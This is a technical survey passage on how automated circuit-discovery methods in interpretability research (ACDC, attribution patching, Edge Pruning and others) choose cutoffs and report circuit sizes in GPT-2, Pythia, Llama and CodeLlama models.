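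The 72 heads answer 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model, while random circuits of the same size get almost none right. That gives a faithfulness of 1.00 as measured by accuracy, but a circuit can give the right answer a much lower probability than the full model does and still rank it first. Prakash and colleagues also kept all the MLPs, because they were interested in how information moves between tokens.

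As in the name circuit, a node here is a head at one token position, so some heads appear more than once. Haklay and colleagues count 64 heads, but they list head 11.23 in three groups and head 12.23 in two, which leaves 61 different heads. Treating such a number as a count of heads slightly overstates how much of the model is involved.

The same search found 175 heads in two versions of the model that were trained further on arithmetic and answer 82% of the questions correctly. The original 72 heads already reach 88% or 89% of those models' accuracy, so most of the larger circuit adds fairly little accuracy.

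*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two circuits in GPT-2 medium, one for the name task and one for a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. The name circuit has 29 heads and the colour circuit has 28, with 25 shared between them. These sizes largely result from keeping a fixed percentage of heads, the top 2%, at each stage of path patching. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads, so each stage keeps seven or eight, and a search with four stages can return only about 30 heads whatever the task.

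A circuit can also leave out heads that explain why a model does a task badly, as the colour circuit does. The S-inhibition heads are active on the colour task, but their signal is too noisy to help, so they fall outside the circuit. When Merullo and colleagues made these heads and the negative name mover act as they do on the name task, the model's accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

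MLPs matter more in some tasks than in others. Conmy and colleagues describe a circuit that completes sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. An automated search found the circuit, and researchers then checked its main path by hand. That path runs through five heads, but the node with the most incoming connections is an MLP at the word "is", so reporting only the five heads would leave out much of what the analysis found.

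*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies the largest model in this group, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It identifies what it calls a "small set" of heads and MLPs that matter for the output on multiple-choice questions. The set covers the end of the computation, where the model converts the right answer into the letter of its option, so its size is not comparable with that of a circuit traced back to the input.

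A small model trained for one task can need far fewer heads for it than GPT-2 small does. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained small models on the name task and found that a single layer with two heads and no MLPs solves it perfectly. A model with two layers of one head each does about as well.

| Task | Model | Reported unit and size | Match to the model |
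|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a box | Llama-7B | 72 heads at set positions, all MLPs kept | 100% of accuracy |
| Colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 28 heads, top 2% per stage | Model itself 49.6% accurate |
| Name that appears once | One-layer model trained for the task | 2 heads, the whole model | Identical, since nothing is left out |

The two heads are all the heads in their model, while the 26 heads are 18% of those in GPT-2 small, so by percentage the smaller circuit looks more than five times as large. GPT-2 small learned to predict all kinds of text, and its name circuit reuses general-purpose heads, such as induction heads, that also operate on random sequences of tokens. The count of 26 therefore describes how one general model does the task, which may be possible with fewer heads.

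## Choosing the cutoff in automated circuit search

Researchers decide when an automated search stops by choosing a threshold on each edge's effect, a number of edges to keep, or a faithfulness score to reach. For the same task, model and algorithm, two reasonable choices can give circuits that differ more than sevenfold in size.

### Deleting edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It starts with the whole computational graph and deletes edges, working backwards from the output:

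1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Take the full graph as the current circuit and begin at the output node.
3. Pick one edge into this node, give it its corrupted activation, and measure how far the circuit's predictions now lie from the intact model's.
4. Delete the edge for good if the KL divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise, restore it.
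5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node back, until the search reaches the input.

If $G$ is the full model and $H$ the current circuit, the test for deleting an edge $e$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau,$$

with each term averaged over the prompts.

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can increase the KL divergence, but not the total increase. In the documentation-string model, a run with τ = 0.005 deleted 1,119 of the 1,377 edges. The rule would have allowed a final KL divergence of up to 5.6, but it was only 0.33. τ is therefore a poor guide to faithfulness, which researchers have to measure separately.

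The method is also slow. Each test needs a forward pass over all the prompts, and the split graph of GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges to test. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

### How the threshold sets the size

The table lists circuits that ACDC found using corrupted-prompt ablation.

| Task | Score used in the search | τ | Circuit | KL divergence | Logit difference |
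|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that appears once | KL divergence | 0.0575 | 9 heads | – | – |
| Name that appears once | KL divergence | 0.00398 | 443 edges | – | – |
| Next argument in documentation | KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 edges | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Next argument in documentation | KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 edges | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Next argument in documentation | Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 edges | 0.67 | 0.32 |
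| Later year | Probability difference | 0.01585 | 68 edges | – | – |

On the name task, the nine heads left at τ = 0.0575 all belong to the 26-head circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that these nine are enough to complete the task, although the paper is inconsistent about whether they include any previous token heads. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges, or 1.3% of the total. This larger circuit does include previous token heads, along with both negative name movers and some heads that the hand search had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. The unlisted heads are not necessarily mistakes, since the hand search also had a cutoff and could have missed heads with small effects.

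The two runs use different graphs as well as different thresholds, and the nine heads come from the unsplit graph. Splitting a head divides the effect of each incoming edge among three edges, each of which is more likely to fall below τ, so the same threshold would tend to delete more of the split graph.

The documentation-string runs all use one graph, so they give a cleaner comparison. The 34-edge circuit favours a wrong argument on average, while the 258-edge circuit's logit difference slightly exceeds the model's own 0.48. Yet the 34-edge circuit looks much like the hand-found one, sharing five of its heads and adding head 1.0, which the original researchers also added later. Resemblance to a hand-found circuit is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works.

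The 98-edge circuit comes from a search aimed at maximising the logit difference. It has about a fifth as many edges as the 464-edge version of the hand-found circuit and scores better on both measures.

For the later-year task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which are among the 262 in the edge version of the hand-found circuit. The passages that report this result give no faithfulness score for the 68 edges, so they don't show whether those edges alone can do the task.

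Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC over a range of thresholds, to see how well it separates hand-found edges from the rest whatever the value of τ. They summarise this as an area under a curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. With KL divergence, ACDC reached 0.98 on documentation strings, 0.87 on names and 0.85 on years. With each task's own score, the figures were 0.97, 0.59 and 0.46. The 68-edge circuit came from the year task's own score, so it reflects a favourable threshold in a search that did poorly over the whole range. (The 0.46 is somewhat pessimistic, because of how the researchers joined the points on the curve.)

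### Why a threshold does not carry over

The threshold τ is in the units of the score the search uses. A τ of 0.067 on the logit difference is 14% of the model's score on the documentation-string task but would be 1.6% of its score of 4.11 on the name task. The τ of 0.01585 on the years task applies to a difference in probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

Values of τ are hard to compare across tasks even when every task uses KL divergence. In an example from the induction model, Conmy and colleagues set τ to 0.5623, about 140 times the value that gave 443 edges on the name task. The KL divergence of a fully ablated model depends on how badly the corrupted prompts disrupt the prediction. A rise of 0.05 is negligible if ablating everything raises the divergence to 10, but it is a tenth of the total if ablating everything raises it only to 0.5. Readers therefore need the fully ablated model's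 score to judge the scale of τ.

### Redundant heads and negative heads

The order of the search matters when two parts can stand in for each other. Conmy and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy transformer whose MLP computes

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the outputs of two heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, which makes it an OR gate. When both heads are on, ACDC tests one of them, finds that deleting it changes nothing, and deletes it. The other head is now essential, so it stays. Which head survives depends only on which one the search tested first.

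Real models have similar redundancy, such as the backup heads in the name circuit. ACDC normally tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. For the induction model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by testing lower-numbered heads first, although the numbering is arbitrary.

Negative heads, which push against the right answer, drop out for a different reason. If the search maximises the logit difference, ablating a negative head improves the score, so the search deletes its edges at any threshold. On the name task, these searches never recovered the negative name movers and produced circuits with logit differences above 15. KL divergence penalises excess confidence, so a search that uses it can keep negative heads, but on the name task it did so only at very small thresholds.

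One remedy is to match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. Conmy and colleagues tried this in an early version and found it unstable. Within a single run, the logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0, around a target of 3.55. A helpful edge looks dispensable when the circuit's logit difference is above the target but necessary when it is below, so the outcome again depends on the order of the tests.

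### Scoring all the edges at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate tests with an estimate that covers every edge using two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), predicts how much a task score $L$ would change if an edge carried its corrupted activation:

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

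Here $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the edge's activations on the original and corrupted prompts. The formula assumes that the gradient of the score at the original activation stays constant up to the corrupted one. The method averages the estimate over many pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by its absolute value and keeps the top $k$.

The cutoff $k$ is the size of the circuit. Syed and colleagues report results across all values of $k$ rather than choosing one. The ranking uses absolute values, so edges from negative heads can rank as high as those from helpful heads.

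Edge attribution patching (EAP) needs a task-specific score, such as the logit difference, instead of KL divergence. KL divergence is at its minimum for the intact model, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would estimate every edge's effect as zero.

EAP's estimates can be poor. On the documentation-string task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of ablating single edges, and on the fitted line the real effects were about half the estimates. Halving every estimate would leave the top $k$ edges unchanged, but the scatter around the line affects which edges are selected. Even so, EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on the name and year tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on documentation strings. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. This improved recovery on the documentation-string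 task, but it makes the final circuit size depend on two cutoffs.

A single gradient can also miss an effect completely. When both inputs to the OR gate are 1, a small change to either leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Hanna and colleagues, in the 2024 paper *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a version called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $K$ points on a straight line from the corrupted input $x_0$ to the original input $x_1$:

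$$\text{score}(e) = \big(a_e(x_1) - a_e(x_0)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial L(x^k)}{\partial a_e}, \qquad x^k = x_0 + \tfrac{k}{K}(x_1 - x_0),$$

where $a_e$ is the activation on edge $e$. If both inputs to the OR gate rise together from 0 to 1, each gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each input gets a score of about one half, so a suitable cutoff can keep both, while ACDC would keep only one.

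Like EAP, EAP-IG ranks the edges, and the researcher chooses how many to keep. Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should compare two circuits by their faithfulness, not only by the overlap between their edges.

The highest-scoring edges do not always form connected paths. The usual remedy, described in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), is to select a target number of edges and then remove any that lack a parent or a child. The final count can therefore be a little below the target.

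### Choosing a threshold from a sweep

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five open language models from the Pythia family. In their main task, the model reads a string of unrelated words in which a five-word sequence appears twice, and has to copy the word that followed the sequence the first time. For each model, they tried 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.000001. They discarded any threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence, then chose one of the rest.

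| Model | Edges in the graph | Chosen τ | Share kept | Approximate edges | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 0.00063 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 0.00025 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 0.00063 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.50 |

The totals fit a graph with one input per head and no edges from a layer's heads to the MLP in the same layer, since attention and MLP run in parallel in Pythia. The percentages therefore aren't directly comparable to those for graphs that split each head's input.

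Makou and colleagues' formula deletes an edge only if the total KL divergence stays below τ. The original algorithm, by Conmy and colleagues, instead compares τ with the rise in KL divergence from each deletion. The software Makou and colleagues used must have done the same, because every KL divergence in the table is at least 150 times its threshold.

Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, and the larger model has the sparser circuit. However, the larger model's threshold is 2.5 times as high, and its circuit matches the model less closely. Moving to the next threshold in the sweep changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, which is more than the gap between these two models. The table is therefore poor evidence that the larger model needs fewer edges.

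In the same study, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy in models above 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the top-$k$ rule, which can keep edges that don't connect. They measured performance, whereas Syed and colleagues measured agreement with hand-found circuits, so a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

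A cutoff based on performance also needs a test that keeps only the edges in the circuit. Some tests keep every outgoing edge of any node that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. In the Pythia experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A search that stopped at a target accuracy under such a test could report far fewer edges than the circuit needs to reach that accuracy.

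### Accuracy limits, statistical tests and guarantees

Unlike τ, an accuracy limit has the same units on every task. *Circuit Condensation*, which further trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, selects the smallest circuit whose accuracy on 2,000 validation prompts is within 0.05 of the full graph's. Picking the smallest circuit that passes favours circuits that passed by luck, so the researchers held out another 1,000 prompts for a final check. With the limit set relative to the original model's accuracy, all 96 selected circuits passed on the validation prompts and 91 passed on the held-out prompts.

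A circuit that passes a cutoff can still contain unnecessary edges. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to published circuits and reports that removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model. The published sizes of these two circuits are therefore upper limits on the number of edges their tasks require.

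*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. If removing a certain group of parts always breaks faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from that group. The lower bound is therefore the size of the smallest set that includes a part from every such group. In the OR gate, the two heads form one such group, and the bound is one head.

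Finding all the groups takes a lot of computation, so the experiments considered only groups of up to three parts. The resulting bound is still valid but may be below the true minimum. Some circuits matched the bound exactly, which proves that no smaller circuit would meet the same guarantee. Stronger guarantees took longer to obtain. The fastest procedure gave the largest circuits, a more thorough search gave smaller ones, and the slowest procedure came closest to the true minimum.

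Setting the cutoff from the distribution of scores avoids hand-tuning but can fix the circuit's size in advance. *Beyond Patching* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the 90th percentile of a score, so about a tenth of the units exceed it whatever the scores are. This is reasonable for sorting units by how they are active across tasks, as the paper does, but using it to decide circuit membership would make every circuit about the same share of the model.

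### Sizes that change with the sample

A cutoff can also give different circuits on different samples of the same prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested methods from the EAP family on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, ran the search on each one and compared the circuits in pairs. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges.

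Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8. At 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. *Certified Circuits* (2026) shows that higher stability is possible, at least in image classifiers. Its method guarantees that circuits withstand limited changes to the dataset, and the overlap between runs with different random seeds averaged 0.973.

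The scoring method also matters. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying how they estimated each edge's effect, how they combined the estimates, and which type of ablation they used.

| Task | Edges in the circuit | Share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Later year | 10 to 33 | 19% to 41% |
| Name that appears once | 3 to 12 | 69% to 82% |
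| Subject-verb agreement | 16 to 25 | 73% to 76% |

On the year task, the circuits from six of the seven settings fail to match the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, although they range from 10 to 28 edges. The 10-edge and 28-edge circuits share only three edges. Equally faithful circuits can therefore differ in both size and edges. The circuits for the name task are tiny, but they fail to match the model on most prompts, so they aren't evidence that the task needs only a few edges.

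Better estimates reduce some of this variation. Wu and colleagues changed EAP-IG to weight each gradient along the path by how far the edge's activation moves at that step. They compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each. At the same number of edges, the new method's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

Researchers also found differences between circuits that a better estimate can't remove, because the model itself handles some sentence templates differently. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The researchers compared these circuits at the size where the average faithfulness error fell below 0.2. A single circuit for both groups would need edges from each, so its size depends on which templates the dataset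 includes.

Researchers can deal with unstable edges by repeating the search and keeping the edges that recur. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times, on fresh samples, for each of five groups of words of differing frequency. Even within a group, the average Jaccard index between runs was only 0.385 in Pythia-1.4b. The edges that appeared in all five groups recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, depending on the model, and the share was lowest in the largest model. A circuit of the edges found in most groups recovered at least 99% of the performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The number of groups in which an edge must appear is therefore another cutoff that affects the circuit's size and faithfulness.

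## Learned edge masks in GPT-2 and CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, Edge Pruning, uses optimisation to search for the set of edges that works best together. It trains a number between 0 and 1 for every edge at once, so that the circuit matches the model as closely as possible while most of the numbers go to 0. ACDC instead tests edges one at a time and never goes back to an earlier edge, while attribution patching scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place.

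### How the masks work

The model's own weights stay fixed. Each edge from part $j$ to part $i$ has a mask $z_{ji}$, which blends two versions of the signal on that edge:

$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\big]\right).$$

Here $f_i$ is the computation that part $i$ performs, $y_j$ is the output of part $j$ on the original prompt, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on a corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge, and a mask of 0 is ordinary corrupted-prompt ablation. A mask of 0.3 passes on 30% of the original signal and 70% of the corrupted one. The blend changes smoothly with the mask, so gradient descent can adjust all the masks at once. This takes more memory, because each part receives its own blend of earlier outputs, so the software has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream.

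Training minimises the KL divergence between model and circuit, plus a penalty that depends on the current sparsity $s$ and a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Training also updates the two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in the direction that increases the penalty, so the penalty for missing the target grows for as long as the circuit misses it. In the GPT-2 experiments, $t$ rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Adding random noise to the masks and clipping extreme values pushes most masks to exactly 0 or 1.

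A second set of masks covers whole nodes, and an edge remains only if its own mask and its source node's mask both remain. Bhaskar and colleagues added the node masks after finding it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone.

The last step rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The software uses the average of all the masks as the share of edges to keep, then searches for the rounding threshold that keeps that share. The threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8, and researchers can change it to get a circuit of any size they want.

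### The target is a choice

The size of an Edge Pruning circuit therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of edge target, node target and rounding rule. Runs tend to settle at an edge sparsity slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues recommend setting the target above 1, a sparsity that no circuit can reach. They used targets of up to 1.1 for GPT-2 small. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) controls the size more directly, by searching for the rounding threshold that brings edge sparsity close to 98%.

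A stable size across repeated runs is then weak evidence that a task has a natural size. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points on each of three tasks, with the same targets each time. The sparsities barely varied, as expected, and the KL divergences were also stable. The edges varied more, with a Jaccard index between pairs of circuits of mostly 0.5 to 0.7. Two circuits of equal size in that range share 67% to 82% of their edges.

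### Results in GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) on prompts that none of the searches had used. The three methods perform similarly at low sparsity on the pronoun task and on the name task with a single sentence template. Edge Pruning does better on the year task and on a version of the name task with 30 templates. On the latter, an Edge Pruning circuit at 98.8% sparsity (roughly 390 edges) matches the model as well as an ACDC circuit at 96.8% (roughly 1,040 edges).

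The comparison is just as clear at equal size. The table gives results for the 30-template name task at 96.6% sparsity, which leaves about 1,100 edges.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Search time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |

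Bhaskar and colleagues give a KL divergence of 0.69 for picking one of the two names at random. By that standard, ACDC and EAP circuits of this size are poor models of GPT-2 small, and readers can learn little about the task from a count of 1,100 edges unless they also know which method chose them.

Another limit of Edge Pruning is that the circuits sparse enough to draw do not score well. Bhaskar and colleagues drew only circuits with more than 99.7% sparsity, because denser ones had too many edges to fit in a figure. The pronoun circuit they drew has about 70 edges and picks the right pronoun 55% of the time, barely above chance. The year circuit, with about 75 edges, keeps a clear preference for valid years (a probability difference of 0.44) but has a KL divergence of 0.40.

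Two further tests support the method. It recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from known programs. In GPT-2 small, every edge whose removal clearly changed the full model's output also mattered in the circuit. Removing some other edges did not affect the full model but slightly affected the circuit, perhaps because the circuit lacks the model's backup parts.

### Two circuits in CodeLlama-13B

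Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to the instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The task is to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Each expression has three to six True or False values and brackets nested up to three deep. One set of prompts opens with an instruction to evaluate the expression, and the other gives three solved examples instead. They searched for a circuit with each set to find out whether the model uses the same mechanism for both. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

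In the table, accuracy is the share of correct answers, and exact match is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Exact match, instruction | Exact match, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
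| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

The two circuits keep 0.027% and 0.038% of the edges, for sparsities of 99.97% and 99.96%. Each comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt, but accuracy somewhat overstates how closely the circuits match the model. The instruction circuit loses only 2.75 points of accuracy, yet its answers differ from the model's on 10% of prompts. If both always answer True or False, only the model is right on about 6.4% of prompts and only the circuit on about 3.6%, and these differences partly cancel in the accuracy score.

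The 653 shared edges are 62.7% of the smaller circuit and 44.6% of the larger one. Two random sets of these sizes would share less than half an edge on average, so the overlap is about 1,660 times chance (Bhaskar and colleagues report over 1,700). The shared edges alone get 72.5% of the instruction prompts right. They conclude that one mechanism explains a large part of the behaviour in both settings. On prompts with examples, however, accuracy drops from 87.25% to 68.25%, which shows that the shared edges are far from the whole mechanism.

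The settings influenced the figure of 1,041 edges, although nobody chose it in advance. The edge target was 1.2, which again no circuit can reach, and the node target was 0.7. Bhaskar and colleagues report one circuit for each kind of prompt and don't plot accuracy against size. Their result therefore shows that about a thousand edges are enough for this level of accuracy, but not whether a few hundred would be enough.

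The learned mask's edge count matches the 1,041-edge version of the hand-found name circuit in GPT-2 small only by coincidence. The hand-found circuit's count comes from a rule for converting its 26 heads into edges, while the mask's count depends on where the training run ended. Their faithfulness scores also can't be compared directly, because 79% of a logit difference and 90% of True or False answers measure different things.

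### What the researchers could interpret

Only a small part of the CodeLlama circuits has been explained so far. In the circuit found with examples, Bhaskar and colleagues identified two connected heads. In an expression such as "a or b", head 8.16 attends from the operator "or" to the previous token, "a". Head 10.24 attends from "b" to the operator and receives head 8.16's output from that position. Head 10.24 therefore has access to both values and the operator, so the pair could compute the expression's value.

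The same attention pattern appears when "a" is a long bracketed expression whose value the model may not have computed yet. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the model predicts this value, proceeds to the next step, and checks the prediction later. That would let it compute seemingly sequential steps in parallel. They did not test the idea by intervening on the heads, and they left a full account of both circuits to future work. They conclude that circuits with more than a thousand edges remain hard to interpret, even at 99.97% sparsity.

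### Starting from attribution scores

Edge Pruning is slow because it starts with every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP first, and Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. EAP removes the lowest-scoring edges under a deliberately lenient threshold. Edge Pruning then runs on the remaining edges, using their EAP scores to set the initial mask values.

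On the name task in GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, the hybrid took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds for Edge Pruning alone. Faithfulness hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for the hybrid and 0.190 for Edge Pruning, and logit differences of 3.42 and 3.48. The lenient threshold matters because the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, get low scores individually. EAP alone lost some of these heads at high sparsity, while the hybrid kept all four.

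At 94% sparsity, about 1,950 edges remain, nearly twice as many as in the edge version of the hand-found circuit. The search was faster, but the circuit it found was not smaller. Gu and colleagues suggest that the speedup could help with larger models, but they tested only this task and this model.

### Changing what the masks optimise

The loss function also affects circuit size. Yu, Niu and colleagues (*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, 2024) object to KL divergence because it penalises a circuit for changes unrelated to the task. They also object to corrupted-prompt ablation because corrupted activations still carry much of the original information. Their method, DiscoGP, replaces removed edges with zeros and trains masks on individual weights as well as edges. Its loss rewards the circuit for giving the model's answer, rewards the rest of the model for failing the task, and penalises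 larger circuits.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such choices matter in GPT-2 small. On the name task, Edge Pruning kept an average of 499 edges when trained on KL divergence, and 320 when trained only to prefer the right name. The smaller circuits were slightly more accurate, at 98.7% compared with 97.0%, but their training objective was easier because it did not require matching the model's probabilities for every other word. The ablation method has an even larger effect. With ACDC at one fixed threshold, the average circuit had 353 edges under corrupted-prompt ablation and 2,195 under zero ablation.

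Chen and colleagues then used DiscoGP's edge masks to look for different circuits for the same task. They added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits and found two for the name task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both pick the right name on every prompt, but they share only 96 edges, about twice the 46 expected for two random sets of these sizes. In 20 runs without the penalty, circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in every run. Under these settings, the method thus finds circuits of about a thousand edges fairly consistently, though which edges they include varies from run to run.

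Combining the edges that recurred across runs also produced a circuit of three edges that picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This circuit probably uses a shortcut. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head should attend equally to every earlier token. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right one once, so the head would lower the wrong name's score more. Counting names this way gives the right answer without most of the steps in the 26-head circuit, and a metric that only checks which of the two names ranks higher cannot distinguish the two methods.

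### Masks on heads and neurons

A circuit can have few edges and still include most of the model's nodes. The first of Chen and colleagues' two name circuits keeps 3.6% of the edges but 68% of the nodes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) therefore mask nodes rather than edges, at several levels: attention and MLP blocks, heads, and single neurons. Removing a block removes everything inside it. They set a weight $\lambda$ on the size penalty instead of a target size.

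For the year task in GPT-2 small, the node-mask circuit has nine heads and six MLPs, with a KL divergence of 0.048. It is close in size to the hand-found circuit traced back to the input, which has ten heads and eight MLPs. An Edge Pruning circuit with a similar KL divergence, 0.044, involves 36 heads and all 12 MLPs. On the name task, the node masks keep 34 heads and six MLPs, while Edge Pruning keeps 82 heads and 12 MLPs. The node-mask circuit is smaller partly because it is less faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169 for Edge Pruning.

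*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also compares learned masks with attribution-based pruning, but in models with few nonzero weights. Its masks, trained on individual activations, gave much smaller circuits at every level of task loss.

### Other circuits in models above a billion parameters

Since the CodeLlama study, researchers have searched for component-level circuits in several other large models, though not always with learned masks. The table lists the circuits with a reported size and a known total, except the Pythia circuits described earlier.

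| Model and task | Circuit and full-graph total | Sparsity | Match to the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, logic with an instruction | 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges | 99.97% | Same answer on 90% of prompts | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-13B, logic with examples | 1,464 of 3,872,820 edges | 99.96% | Same answer on 91.25% of prompts | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one exam question | About 5,000 of 386,713 edges | 98.7% | About 60% of performance | Wu and Barez |
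| Llama-3.2-1B, names | 58 of 512 heads, 12 of 16 MLPs | 88.7% of heads, 25% of MLPs | Described as close | Haider and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 92 of 1,024 heads, 23 of 32 MLPs | 91.0% of heads, 28.1% of MLPs | Described as close | Haider and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pronouns | 32 of 512 heads, 10 of 16 MLPs | 93.8% of heads, 37.5% of MLPs | Described as close | Haider and colleagues |
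| Llama-3.1-8B, pronouns | 56 of 1,024 heads, 19 of 32 MLPs | 94.5% of heads, 40.6% of MLPs | Described as close | Haider and colleagues |

The head and MLP counts for the Llama models follow from the percentages that Haider and colleagues report. For both tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's circuit is sparser than the smaller model's but contains more heads, because the larger model has twice as many heads in total.

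The exam-question row comes from Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, who look for a circuit that explains the answer to a single question. The questions come from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests on school and professional subjects. Their total of 386,713 edges matches the formula for the split graph if shared keys and values count once for every query head. They measure faithfulness as

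$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M)-L(C)}{L(M)-L(M')}\right|,\,1\right),$$

where $L$ is the chosen score, $M$ the model on the question, $C$ the circuit, and $M'$ the model on a corrupted version of the question. Unlike the usual ratio, this score stays between 0 and 1, and it falls if the circuit does better than the model as well as if it does worse.

The search method makes a large difference. On astronomy questions, circuits from EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, or a quarter of the model, before they beat randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez noticed that scores computed on a paraphrase of a question sometimes gave a good circuit when scores from the question itself did not. They therefore generate several candidate circuits and keep the best, reaching 60% with about 5,000 edges. Part of that improvement may come from choosing the best circuit on a single question, so the circuit may not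 work on another question of the same kind.

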